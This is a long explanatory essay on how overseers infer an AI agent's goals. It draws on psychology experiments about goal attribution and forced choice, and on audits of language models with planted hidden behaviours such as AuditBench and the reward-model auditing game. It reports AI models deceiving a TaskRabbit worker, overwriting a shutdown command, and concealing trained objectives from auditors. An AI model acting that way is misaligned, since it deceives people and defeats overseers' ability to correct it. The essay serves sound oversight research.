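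An overseer could use the same kind of search to test an agent that someone else trained. She would need to know the intended reward and have a way to generate levels, but she wouldn't need to guess in advance which wrong goal the agent might have learned. This is a more systematic version of shuffling everything movable in the room with the lamp. The search would give her examples of levels where the agent does badly, which are a good starting point for working out its goal, though they wouldn't identify the goal on their own.

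In practice, the search works less well than the theorem implies. The strongest method edited promising levels to make new ones and calculated regret exactly. It worked in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was distinguishing. But calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result on each level, and an overseer will often have to estimate it from the best result so far. In keys and chests, agents rarely did well on the distinguishing levels by luck, so these estimates were too low and the method did worse than ordinary training.

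The search can also find only levels that its generator can produce. When there were no distinguishing levels at the start, it succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The overseer no longer has to list the agent's possible goals, but she still has to decide which parts of the agent's world can change.

As another remedy, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every explanation that fits the training data and asking a human when the explanations disagree. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the coin problem, similarly proposes learning several hypotheses about the reward. An agent that kept both "coin" and "end of the level" as possible goals could stop and ask when it first saw a coin in the middle of a level. But an agent that asked whenever its hypotheses disagreed might ask too often to be much use.

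## How people come up with the goals they attribute

Researchers had to think up the goals in most of the lists so far. Someone who opens a fridge lets out cold air, turns on a small light, uses a little electricity and gets the milk. Any of these could be the purpose, but hardly anyone watching would consider the light. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) observe that a few kinds of effect seem to stand out as likely goals, such as obtaining an object, arriving somewhere, or helping or harming someone. They leave open why these effects stand out.

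### Triangles with motives

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened.

Only one woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she ended up calling the large triangle "he". The others all saw living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen wrote a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, the men fight, and she goes into a room to get out of the way.

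Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and answer ten questions, including "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" and "Why did the circle go into the house?" These questions imply that the shapes have personalities and reasons for acting. All but one of the women described the big triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". All 36 gave a reason why the circle went into the house, and 33 said it was frightened or wanted shelter.

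Of the 34 women who could write whatever they liked, only 14 mentioned any cause for this movement, and 11 of those 14 also thought the disc was hiding. So the questions didn't change the most popular motive much, but everyone who was asked gave a motive, while fewer than half of the women writing freely did. Similarly, an overseer who asks her colleagues what an agent was trying to achieve may hear a goal from people who would not have mentioned one unprompted.

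People also saw different motives in the same movement. When the disc entered the house, they usually said it was hiding, but when the large triangle entered, they said it was chasing the disc. Heider and Simmel concluded that observers infer a motive from what happens before, after and nearby, because the movement alone doesn't reveal it.

Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to 44 women. All but two still saw the shapes as people, but their stories varied much more. One woman saw a man struggling with fate, another a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another two parents arguing over a child. In one scene of the reversed film, the small shapes moved behind the large triangle, and nine women gave a definite account of why. Four said the small shapes were chasing the large triangle, which they described as timid, cowardly, cautious or guilty. The other five said the large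 triangle was leading. Most of them saw it as a bully or otherwise domineering, though one saw a good businessman with something to sell. Heider and Simmel thought the choice between chasing and leading depended on what kind of person the viewer took the triangle to be.

None of these viewers could be right or wrong, because cardboard has no goals. The experiment shows which goals occur to people, but not how well they judge an agent that has a goal.

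### Rating goals that someone else has marked

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. Its theory, *inverse planning*, is that people expect an agent to take a fairly efficient route to its goal, and work backwards from the route it takes to infer that goal. The theory uses the same noisy-rational model as the overseer's calculations, but to describe how people think.

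Sixteen people watched films of a dot moving through a maze with three marked places, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The researchers told them that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species, heading for a goal. Each film paused partway, and the participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two against it.

People took into account the routes the alien could have chosen but didn't. If it walked around the wall when a gap in it offered a shortcut to B, they thought B was less likely to be its goal. If the wall had no gap, the same walk didn't help them choose between A and B. When an alien that had ignored the gap later turned towards B anyway, they quickly changed their answer to B.

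Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. They then showed another 16 people the whole route and asked which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes | Ratings during the film | Ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
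| The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It has one final goal but may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals did best, but the last model, a crude rule of thumb, did nearly as well because the two made similar predictions for most of the films. The rule of thumb failed mainly when the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well but its earlier route favoured one of them, because people took the whole route into account.

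The fixed-goal model could explain a change of direction only as a mistake. It therefore matched people's ratings best when the researchers set β to 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model with changing goals. The overseer in the lamp example similarly lowered the agent's assumed reliability to explain its visits to other rooms.

These correlations show how people weigh three given goals, but they can't show how people would have come up with those goals, because the cover story and the letters on the screen supplied them. The researchers also scaled each person's ratings to add up to one. A participant who thought the alien was exploring the maze had no way to report this, and her ratings would have looked like uncertainty about A, B and C.

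In Baker and colleagues' opening example, a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically or have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that we don't know about, such as posting a letter. An observer has to think of the letter to consider it, but nobody had to think of a possible goal like that in the maze. Malle and Holbrook (2012) similarly complain that, in earlier research on goal inferences, psychologists wrote descriptions of behaviour that were meant to imply goals.

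### Guessing without a list

The program that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in 2020 also started from a given set of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied what people do when they aren't given a set. The researchers showed 100 people animations in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Each person saw 8 of the 16 scenarios and knew only that the word was an English word of three to eight letters. The animation paused at several points, and participants could type in as many guesses as they liked and delete old ones.

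The available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. It seems unlikely that people consider hundreds of words after every move, so the researchers proposed that people use a less demanding two-step process.

The first step is to use partial results to generate candidate goals. If the blocks already spell "ink" and there is a spare "p", the word "pink" comes to mind. The program does this with statistics about which letters tend to follow each other in English. It usually completes the tower that has just grown. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the program considers whether the agent was moving a block out of the way to reach another one.

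The second step is to ask whether someone with that goal would have acted this way. If the agent now puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" is no longer plausible, because the agent would have to take the "t" off again. The program gives each candidate a weight:

weight = P(word and actions) ÷ Q(word)

P(word and actions) is the word's prior probability multiplied by how well it explains the agent's actions, and Q(word) is the probability that the first step suggests it. Dividing by Q stops a word from gaining credibility just because it comes to mind easily. The program then draws a small number of candidates to keep, favouring those with the highest weights, and repeats both steps after the next move.

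Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this hybrid with a program that considered every possible word (exact inference) and one that only completed partial words (guessing alone). They designed four kinds of scenario to separate them:

- **Straightforward words**, which people could guess by completing what was already there.
- **Irrational alternatives**, in which some tempting completions made no sense given the agent's moves.
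- **Misleading openings**, in which the first moves suggested a wrong word but were only preparation for the right one.
- **Uncommon words**, such as "chump", "wizard" and "banish".

### How closely the programs matched people

The researchers measured the similarity between two sets of probabilities by dividing their overlap by their combined total, counting the overlap only once. Scores range from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. For example, if people were evenly split between "make" and "take" and a program gave "take" a probability of 1, the score would be 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33.

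The hybrid scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many candidates it kept. Exact inference scored 0.31, and guessing alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32. None of these is a close match, but people don't agree perfectly with each other either. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves, the halves scored 0.44 against each other. The best hybrid closed about a third of the gap between exact inference and 0.44.

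That version kept only two candidates at a time. It also came closest to matching how much people's guesses varied. It was about as accurate as exact inference but took roughly 0.08 seconds per move instead of 7.3.

This doesn't prove that people hold only two goals in mind, partly because participants may have thought of more words than they typed. The study's bonus discouraged long lists. A correct answer earned 10 cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, so someone who thought "take" had a 60% chance of being right and "make" a 40% chance could expect 6 cents from entering "take" alone, but only 5 cents from entering both.

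The scenarios with irrational alternatives gave the best evidence that people check their guesses against the agent's actions. In one, the agent stacked "m" on "f", which made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People's judgements reflected this, as did those of the two programs that accounted for the agent's planning, but judgements based on guessing alone did not. Across the scenarios of this kind, people were considerably more accurate than guessing alone.

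The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 sets of answers because the participant never changed their guesses or never deleted any. They attributed this to participants not following the instructions. If some of these participants had instead failed to reconsider their early guesses, the published results slightly overstate how well people do this.

### Misleading openings and uncommon words

After a misleading opening, people were slow to give up their early ideas. In one scenario, they still favoured "atom" and "custom" at the eighth move, as did the hybrid with two candidates. Versions of the hybrid that kept more candidates tended to avoid this, because they proposed more new words after each move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may look for new candidates only at certain moments. An overseer who has thought of a goal that fits the AI's behaviour reasonably well may see no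 reason to look for another.

When the word was "chump", the researchers chose moves that made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people didn't enter "chump" until the twelfth and last move. Exact inference also treated "chump" as a rare word, but gave it a significant probability by the tenth move. It did so earlier because "chump" was on its list from the start, whereas people had to think of the word first.

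Suppose the right word has a 1% chance of coming up each time an observer looks for a candidate. An observer who proposes two words after each of 12 moves makes 24 attempts, and the chance of never proposing the right word is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. With 50 proposals after each move, or 600 in total, that chance falls to about 0.2%. Human overseers can't make 600 serious guesses about one agent's goal, and even AI auditors sometimes fail to form the right hypothesis.

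Asking several people to write down their guesses separately might help, since participants often thought of different words. It would help less with a word like "chump", which most people missed.

The word game was also easier than judging an AI agent's goal because participants knew to look for an English word. If the agent had been sorting the blocks by colour, no English word would have been right. People also know from long practice how half-finished words usually end. They have much less experience with AI agents, and might assume an agent wants whatever a person would have wanted.

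### Whether people assume intention by default

An observer also has to decide whether an action had a purpose at all. Rosset (2008) argued in *It's no accident* that people automatically interpret behaviour as intentional and need extra thought to see it as an accident. In one experiment, people judging whether sentences described deliberate or accidental acts chose "deliberate" more often under time pressure. In another, some people judged whether acts were intentional and others judged whether they were pleasant. Those who judged intention later remembered more of the accidental acts, which fits the idea that recognising an accident takes more thought.

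Later results are mixed. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found that time pressure did not make people more likely to see ambiguous actions as intentional. People responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions.

Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues, in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, showed 41 people videos of a finger strapped to a button and told them that sometimes the person pressed the button and sometimes a device pulled the finger down. The device was fake, and an experimenter moved the button by hand. When the finger was bent, as it normally is when someone presses a button, people called the movement intentional 72% of the time in the first half of the session and 63% in the second. When it was straight, they did so 25% and 29% of the time. Across both finger positions,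 the average was a little under half, so they had no general tendency to see intention.

People were also quicker to call the movement intentional when the finger was bent, and quicker to call it unintentional when it was straight. Tidoni and colleagues conclude that people compare what they see with what a deliberate action usually looks like.

If that is right, an observer can overlook real intent or attribute a motive that isn't there. Tidoni and colleagues worry that when someone wearing a clumsy exoskeleton does something on purpose, others might think it was an accident. Similarly, an AI agent that pursues a goal in an unfamiliar way might seem to be malfunctioning. An agent whose behaviour looks familiar might seem to have a human motive when it is acting for some other reason.

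People readily see minds in nonhuman things. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that adults attribute mental states to moving shapes even when told not to. Summerfield and colleagues note that this tendency is prominent in how people treat computers, and stronger when a machine imitates human social and emotional behaviour. When a chatbot apologises for a mistake, for instance, people may think of motives they would not consider for a spreadsheet.

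### What researchers thought the apes were saying

Expert observers can also start with too few explanations. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on *scheming*, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their own child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to express new ideas. But ape-language researchers mostly collected impressive examples without working out how often such combinations would happen by chance.

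The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But when he statistically analysed recordings of Nim with his trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. He also considered a more mundane explanation, that chimpanzees had learned to keep signing until they got food or tickles. One of Nim's longest "sentences" had 16 signs, most of them variations on "give orange me". Before Terrace's analysis, researchers had judged the apes' signing by whether it looked like language, without seriously considering other explanations.

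Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in studies of scheming published up to mid-2025. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who tell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The full transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie, much as Nim's trainers prompted his signs.

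In another study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues compare this to claiming that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes. Researchers in a third study described a model as deceptive because it didn't report an unethical request when asked, but the model may not have thought the request was unethical.

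They also point out that a small, close-knit group who worry about powerful AI wrote most of these papers, which creates a risk of groupthink. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' results suggest another reason for concern. If people draw their candidates from what they know best, researchers who have read the same arguments about AI will tend to think of the same motives and may all miss the same alternative.

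Summerfield and colleagues accept that models could learn to scheme from the many human schemes in their training data, and they don't argue that scheming is unlikely in future models. They also praise the field for sharing data and using more control conditions. They use the comparison with ape research to warn about methods, and it can't show what motive any particular model has.

They also favour the principle that observers shouldn't invoke complex mental processes when a simpler explanation would do. This protects against false confirmations, but an overseer who always prefers the simpler explanation will sometimes miss a real goal. In one study they discuss, researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems and then, partway through, to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command despite being explicitly told not to. The goal of following instructions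 doesn't explain this very well, but a conflict between the two instructions might.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such conflicts with a harmless cover story. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as it resists shutdown, a wish to survive isn't needed to explain the shutdown result. If it resists shutdown much more often, conflicting instructions are probably not the whole explanation.

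## What people do when the right answer is not on their list

The people in the word game could type any word, but psychologists have also studied what happens when people choose from a fixed list that lacks the right answer. These experiments were about emotions in faces, cars that won't start, suspects in police line-ups and strangers' personalities, not AI. But the researchers could change the list and keep everything else the same, which is hard to do in a real investigation of an AI agent.

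### Faces without the right word

Many studies of how people recognise emotions use a *forced-choice* format. Participants look at a photograph of a face and must pick one word from a short list of emotions, even if none seems right.

Matsumoto and Ekman (2004), in *The Relationship Among Expressions, Labels, and Descriptions of Contempt*, describe a test of this format by the psychologist Wagner. He showed people faces expressing six emotions, along with some neutral faces. Everyone could choose from the words for those six emotions plus "contempt", but one group could also answer "none of these". For the neutral faces, 90.5% of that group chose "none of these", while 70.4% of the other group chose "contempt".

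If people had picked at random from seven words, only about 14% would have said "contempt". A researcher who saw only the second group's answers might therefore have concluded that these faces looked contemptuous. Wagner suggested that people choose by elimination. Each of the other six words had a face that suited it better, so "contempt" was left for the blank faces. DiGirolamo and Russell call this the "process of elimination hypothesis" in *The emotion seen in a face can be a methodological artifact*.

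People may keep using an answer they reached this way. In experiments, researchers showed 120 children aged two to ten a made-up facial expression among familiar ones and asked them to find the person who felt "pax" or "tolen", which aren't real emotions. The children picked the made-up face, and after two trials they were using the new word for it. Overseers could easily do something similar. If one of them ticks "sabotage" because nothing else on the form fits, the whole team may be calling the incident sabotage a week later.

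People can also agree on an unexpected answer when a face shows a strong emotion. Depending on which emotion words were on the list, a majority of people called the angry expression in Matsumoto and Ekman's published photographs contempt, disgust or frustration. When the list contained both "anger" and "frustration", only 12.5% on average chose "anger". Some of the others may not have been wrong, because anger and frustration overlap, but if anger is the right answer, most people missed it even though it was on the list.

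### Whether elimination explains the agreement

Matsumoto and Ekman think that people do recognise contempt when one corner of the mouth is tightened and raised. They point out that choosing by elimination should increase agreement, yet English speakers agree less about this expression than about others. In one study, 62.5% of Americans called it contempt, while 79% to 98% gave the expected answer for the other six emotions. This isn't a strong reply, because agreement might have been far lower without the list. When 160 English speakers could use any word they liked, only 2% said "contempt".

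Their own experiment is better evidence. They showed 120 students 64 photographs and added "neutral" and "other" to the seven emotion words. "Contempt" was still the most common answer for every contempt face, at 45.9% on average, compared with 11% for random choice. The students called the neutral faces neutral 92% of the time. However, the photographs showed eight kinds of expression, and the list had one word for each, plus "other". A student who was unsure about contempt could still have chosen the word by elimination.

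Matsumoto and Ekman reviewed earlier work and found that people usually recognised contempt if they also saw at least six other emotions, and usually didn't if they saw fewer. They conclude that people need a range of expressions for comparison. But choosing by elimination would produce the same pattern, since each additional kind of face uses up another word. In one experiment by the psychologist James Russell, people who saw only the contempt face most often called it disgust, while people who had just seen six other emotions most often called it contempt.

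When an overseer judges transcripts in a batch and six of them clearly match six motives on a form, the seventh transcript may get the seventh motive by default. Giving each judge only one transcript would prevent this, but it would also remove the comparisons that Matsumoto and Ekman consider useful.

They also found that the difficulty may come from the word "contempt". They gave 95 students a list of eight short stories and asked which one would produce each facial expression. In the contempt story, someone hears an acquaintance brag about an achievement the acquaintance wasn't responsible for. Students chose this story for 64.4% of the contempt faces. But when asked for one word to describe the feeling in the story, they most often answered "annoyed" (20%).

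So people can know what situation an expression belongs to without having a name for the expression. The same may be true of an agent's goals. Two overseers who disagree about whether an agent is "power-seeking" might agree that it would copy its files to another server if it got the chance. Describing candidate goals by what the agent would do next also makes them easier to check.

### What a "none of these" option changes

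Frank and Stennett tested the obvious remedy in *The forced choice paradigm and the perception of facial expression* by adding the option "none of these terms are correct" to the list of emotion words. People then chose it for an unfamiliar expression and stopped agreeing on wrong labels. They still agreed about the standard expressions more often than they would by chance. Adding four more emotion words did not change the usual pattern of agreement.

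*The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition* rejects the worry about forced choice. Its 33 participants identified the expected emotion in 68% of cases for fear and up to 94% for happiness. But they were judging validated photographs of six well-known emotions. The results are reassuring about lists that contain the right answer, but they are little evidence of how people choose when it is missing.

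The wrong answers on a list also affect which answer people choose. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* gives the example of a person cackling with amusement. If the options are amusement, anger, sadness and boredom, anyone can get the right answer by ruling out the implausible ones, so the test uses plausible alternatives. An overseer who lists "wants to help the user" alongside two outlandish motives lets her colleagues choose it by elimination, and she may take their agreement as evidence that the agent is helpful.

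A "none of these" option works well for a face that plainly looks like none of the listed emotions. It should also help when an agent does something that no listed goal explains. It would help much less with the agent that followed the lamp, because when the lamp was in the exit room, someone judging each trial separately would have no reason to answer "none of these".

### Cars that won't start

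An overseer may also have to estimate the probability that the real goal is missing from her list. People seem to be bad at this. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with *fault trees*, branching diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe giving college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start.

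The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh was called "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips that a starting failure had delayed and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. They were told in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

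Other students got a shorter tree that left out the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. The first group had blamed these for 19.5%, 14.4% and 5.1% of delays respectively. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table shows the share of delays each group put under "all other problems". The "rescaled" column shows the share this category would have received if people had forgotten the missing causes entirely and scaled up everything else to make 100%.

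| Who judged, and what was missing | Full tree | Correct share in the short tree | Rescaled | Actual share in the short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 9.7% | 21.5% |

The first group of students responded almost as if the missing causes did not exist. They raised the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2%, and rescaling the remaining causes to total 100% would have given 43.3%. Deleting a candidate from a closed list changes a posterior in the same way. But the students had a catch-all category and an explicit warning that the list was incomplete, and neither made much difference.

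Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics gave the catch-all about 41% of the increase it should have had, compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. Expertise may have helped, although there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. Even so, the mechanics assigned more than half of the missing probability to the wrong causes.

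A second study with students had the same result. People who saw a short tree also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. If this applies to AI agents, an overseer with a short list of bad motives might underestimate both the chance of an unlisted motive and the overall chance that something is wrong.

The comparison with AI has limits. Most people know roughly what makes cars break down, and the students could have named the starting system if someone had asked. An overseer may never have heard of the goal missing from her list. But people who have read a lot about AI may be warier of unknown goals than students are of unknown car trouble.

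### Why the catch-all gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is *availability*, meaning that people judge something to be common if examples come to mind easily, and unlisted causes don't come to mind easily. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs, since a corroded wire might count as a battery problem or as something else. The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and had people come up with causes themselves.

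Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the cause is availability, an overseer should ask her colleagues to write down their own candidate goals before they see hers. If it's ambiguity, she needs clearer definitions. If it's credibility, she could tell them how quickly she wrote the list.

*Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Tversky and Koehler, offers a more general account. It proposes that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Breaking a hypothesis into parts makes it seem more probable, and breaking up its rival makes it seem less probable. In the first fault-tree experiment, students gave a set of causes 46.8% when some were named separately, and 14% when they appeared only as "all other problems".

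An overseer's confidence that an agent wants the exit might therefore depend on how she words the alternative. She would probably give a higher probability to "the lamp, the charger, the window, a spot on the floor or something else" than to "something else", even though both cover the same possibilities. *Support Theory* also reports that the effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The students judged frequencies (the number of delays out of 100), so an overseer who judges the probability that one particular agent has an unlisted goal may do worse than they did.

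Breaking up a hypothesis to correct the problem can also bias judgements, though. The original report on the car experiments, *Fault trees*, found that people thought a cause was more important if they saw it as two branches instead of one. An overseer could make any goal, even a wrong one, look more probable by splitting it. The manager who split "promotion" into three entries made the same mistake, but this effect can occur even if nobody assigns equal priors.

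An overseer also can't rely on feeling unsure when her list is incomplete. Slovic and colleagues also asked 66 people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and when they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. Almost a third gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, which was false. The right answer was always one of the two options, so people were overconfident even when no answer was missing.

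Engineers have made similar mistakes with real systems. The reactor at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems that were supposed to be independent. But their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Someone who considered only separate faults could have calculated a tiny chance of losing all five without making any error in the arithmetic.

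### Line-ups without the offender

In a police line-up, a witness looks at one suspect and several *fillers*, people whom the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent too, the right answer is missing. Psychologists study this by staging a crime in front of witnesses and then leaving the culprit out of the line-up. Many witnesses pick someone anyway, much as people accept the best of a bad lot of theories. The psychologist Gary Wells proposed that these witnesses make a relative judgement, choosing whoever looks most like the person they remember.

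Witnesses are less likely to pick an innocent person if the police warn them that the offender may not be in the lineup. The warning doesn't prevent every mistake, and researchers disagree about how much it reduces correct identifications. But it is only one sentence long, and an overseer could add a similar one to the instructions for anyone who judges an agent's goal, including an AI judge.

The fillers may be a more useful idea to borrow. If 100 witnesses see a six-person line-up that doesn't include the offender, and 60 of them pick someone at random, about 10 will pick the suspect and 50 will pick fillers. The police know that those 50 are wrong, which is a good reason to doubt the other 10. An overseer could likewise add goals that she knows the agent can't have, such as one that depends on information it never received. If her judges often choose these decoys, they are probably guessing,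 and the real goal may not be on the list.

The decoys would have to be plausible. In a police lineup, five bald fillers offer little protection to a long-haired suspect if the witness remembers long hair. Even good decoys wouldn't reveal an unlisted goal that closely resembles a listed one, because the judges would all choose the listed one instead of a decoy.

Witnesses also have to rely on their memory of a crime they saw once, whereas an overseer can usually reread the log or run the agent again.

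### Questions that bring out the expected answer

An overseer's list of candidate goals can also bias what she asks or tests when she runs the agent again. In a 1978 experiment by Snyder and Swann, some people had to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and others whether a stranger was an introvert. They tended to choose questions that would bring out the trait they were testing for. Even people who dread parties will sound fairly outgoing when they have to explain how they would liven up a dull one.

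Language models may be even easier to lead than strangers. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model wants to avoid being shut down, and asks the model how it would stop an engineer from switching it off. The model might supply a plan whether it has that goal or is simply answering the question. A suggested hypothesis can also mislead an AI auditor, which may spend its whole investigation looking for supporting evidence.

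An overseer can have good reason to test for what she expects. Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that looking where you expect a "yes" is often efficient, because the answer can still turn out to be "no". Suppose an agent can face 1,000 kinds of task, 20 of which have a deadline. The overseer thinks it secretly deletes its logs in exactly those 20, but it actually does so in 10 of them and in 10 others. Testing a task with a deadline gives her a 50% chance of discovering that she is wrong, compared with 10 in 980, or about 1%, for a task without one.

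The strategy fails if the real pattern includes everything she expects and more. Suppose the agent actually deletes its logs whenever it has made a mistake, which happens in 100 of the tasks, including all 20 with deadlines. Every test with a deadline will support her theory, however many she runs. She can discover the error only by testing tasks without a deadline, and only about 8% of those would reveal it. So she should probably start with tasks where she expects the behaviour, but save some tests for tasks where she doesn't.

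In later experiments, where some questions separated the two possibilities better than others, people tended to prefer the ones that separated them well. Snyder and Swann's result may therefore be partly due to the questions they offered. But a question that separates extraverts from introverts very well can still mislead, because the answer may have another explanation. For example, someone who would rather stay at home than go to a party may be an introvert, or may have a new baby.

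Unlike Snyder and Swann's interviewers, whose subjects would remember the first question, an overseer can often restart a model from the same point and ask the opposite. If the model writes a good plan for stopping the engineer from switching it off, and after a restart writes an equally good plan for helping the engineer do so, the overseer has learned that it is good at writing plans, but not which goal it has.

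## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

An overseer who audits a real language model rarely finds out whether she was right, so nobody can count the goals she missed. To get a known answer, researchers train a hidden tendency into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. They can then count how often auditors miss this *planted behaviour* and test whether different tools change the result.

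### The first auditing game

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective. Three of the teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*.

The objective was to exploit errors in *reward models*, programs that imitate human ratings and that developers often use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers had their model read about dozens of supposed errors, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate for no reason, and then trained it to exploit them without admitting it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the same documents. Their version wrote numbers with needless decimal places, recommended films nobody had asked about and encouraged people to vote.

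An auditor who noticed the films might conclude that the model wanted to promote films, and one who noticed the decimals might think it wanted to look precise. Each explanation fits part of the behaviour, but wanting a high score from the reward model would explain all of it and also predict habits that the auditor hasn't seen yet. The rebuilt model exploited five errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

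Asking the model about its behaviour didn't help. When a user questioned its odd way of writing probabilities, it replied that it found the format helpful. Inside the network, one measurable feature was active both when the model added decimals and when it recommended films. An auditor who saw this could tell that the two habits had something in common, but she would still have to guess what it was, because in the original model the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text.

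Anthropic also set the original game for AI investigators, which could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that they solved it in 13% of attempts, and that the data search and internal inspection were key to success. The investigators tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many of them in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That gain is modest for so many runs, since just four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The investigators may have shared blind spots, or the pooling may have lost some right answers. The researchers had also developed the investigators on this game, so the success rate might be lower on a new one.

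### Fifty-six models and one investigator

A game with one hidden objective can't show which kinds of objective auditors tend to miss. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include withholding information from users who might harm animals, giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback, and leaning slightly towards Russia's interests in policy discussions.

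Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. Half the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from fictional documents reporting that the model behaved this way. All started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it narrowed its findings to at most ten predictions, and another AI judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this process 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set.

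With chat alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in only 35.5% of runs, even though it had been told in its instructions that there was something to find. It reliably noticed flattery and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary answers.

An auditor's failure to find a behaviour is only meaningful if the model really has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models against the unmodified Qwen3-14B they came from. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only 7 passed, so an auditor who missed the behaviour of one of the other 6 may have had little to find. The larger Llama models, which produced AuditBench's main results, all showed their behaviours more strongly than the unmodified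 Llama. This is reassuring, but it is a weaker test than the one applied to the Qwen models.

Training can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for other oddities and found that some models, after finishing a reply, went on to write the user's next message. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it and reran all the experiments. An investigator that had reported this behaviour would have received no credit, because any answer other than the planted behaviour is scored as wrong, even if it accurately describes what the model does.

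*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should also check whether a model has kept its general abilities. It lists AuditBench among the projects that reported only how often the planted behaviour appears, but AuditBench does include a small check of general abilities. In that check, three retrained models kept about 95% of the original's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or went off topic. An investigator could easily mistake side effects like these for the planted behaviour.

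### How Petri's scenarios changed what the investigator considered

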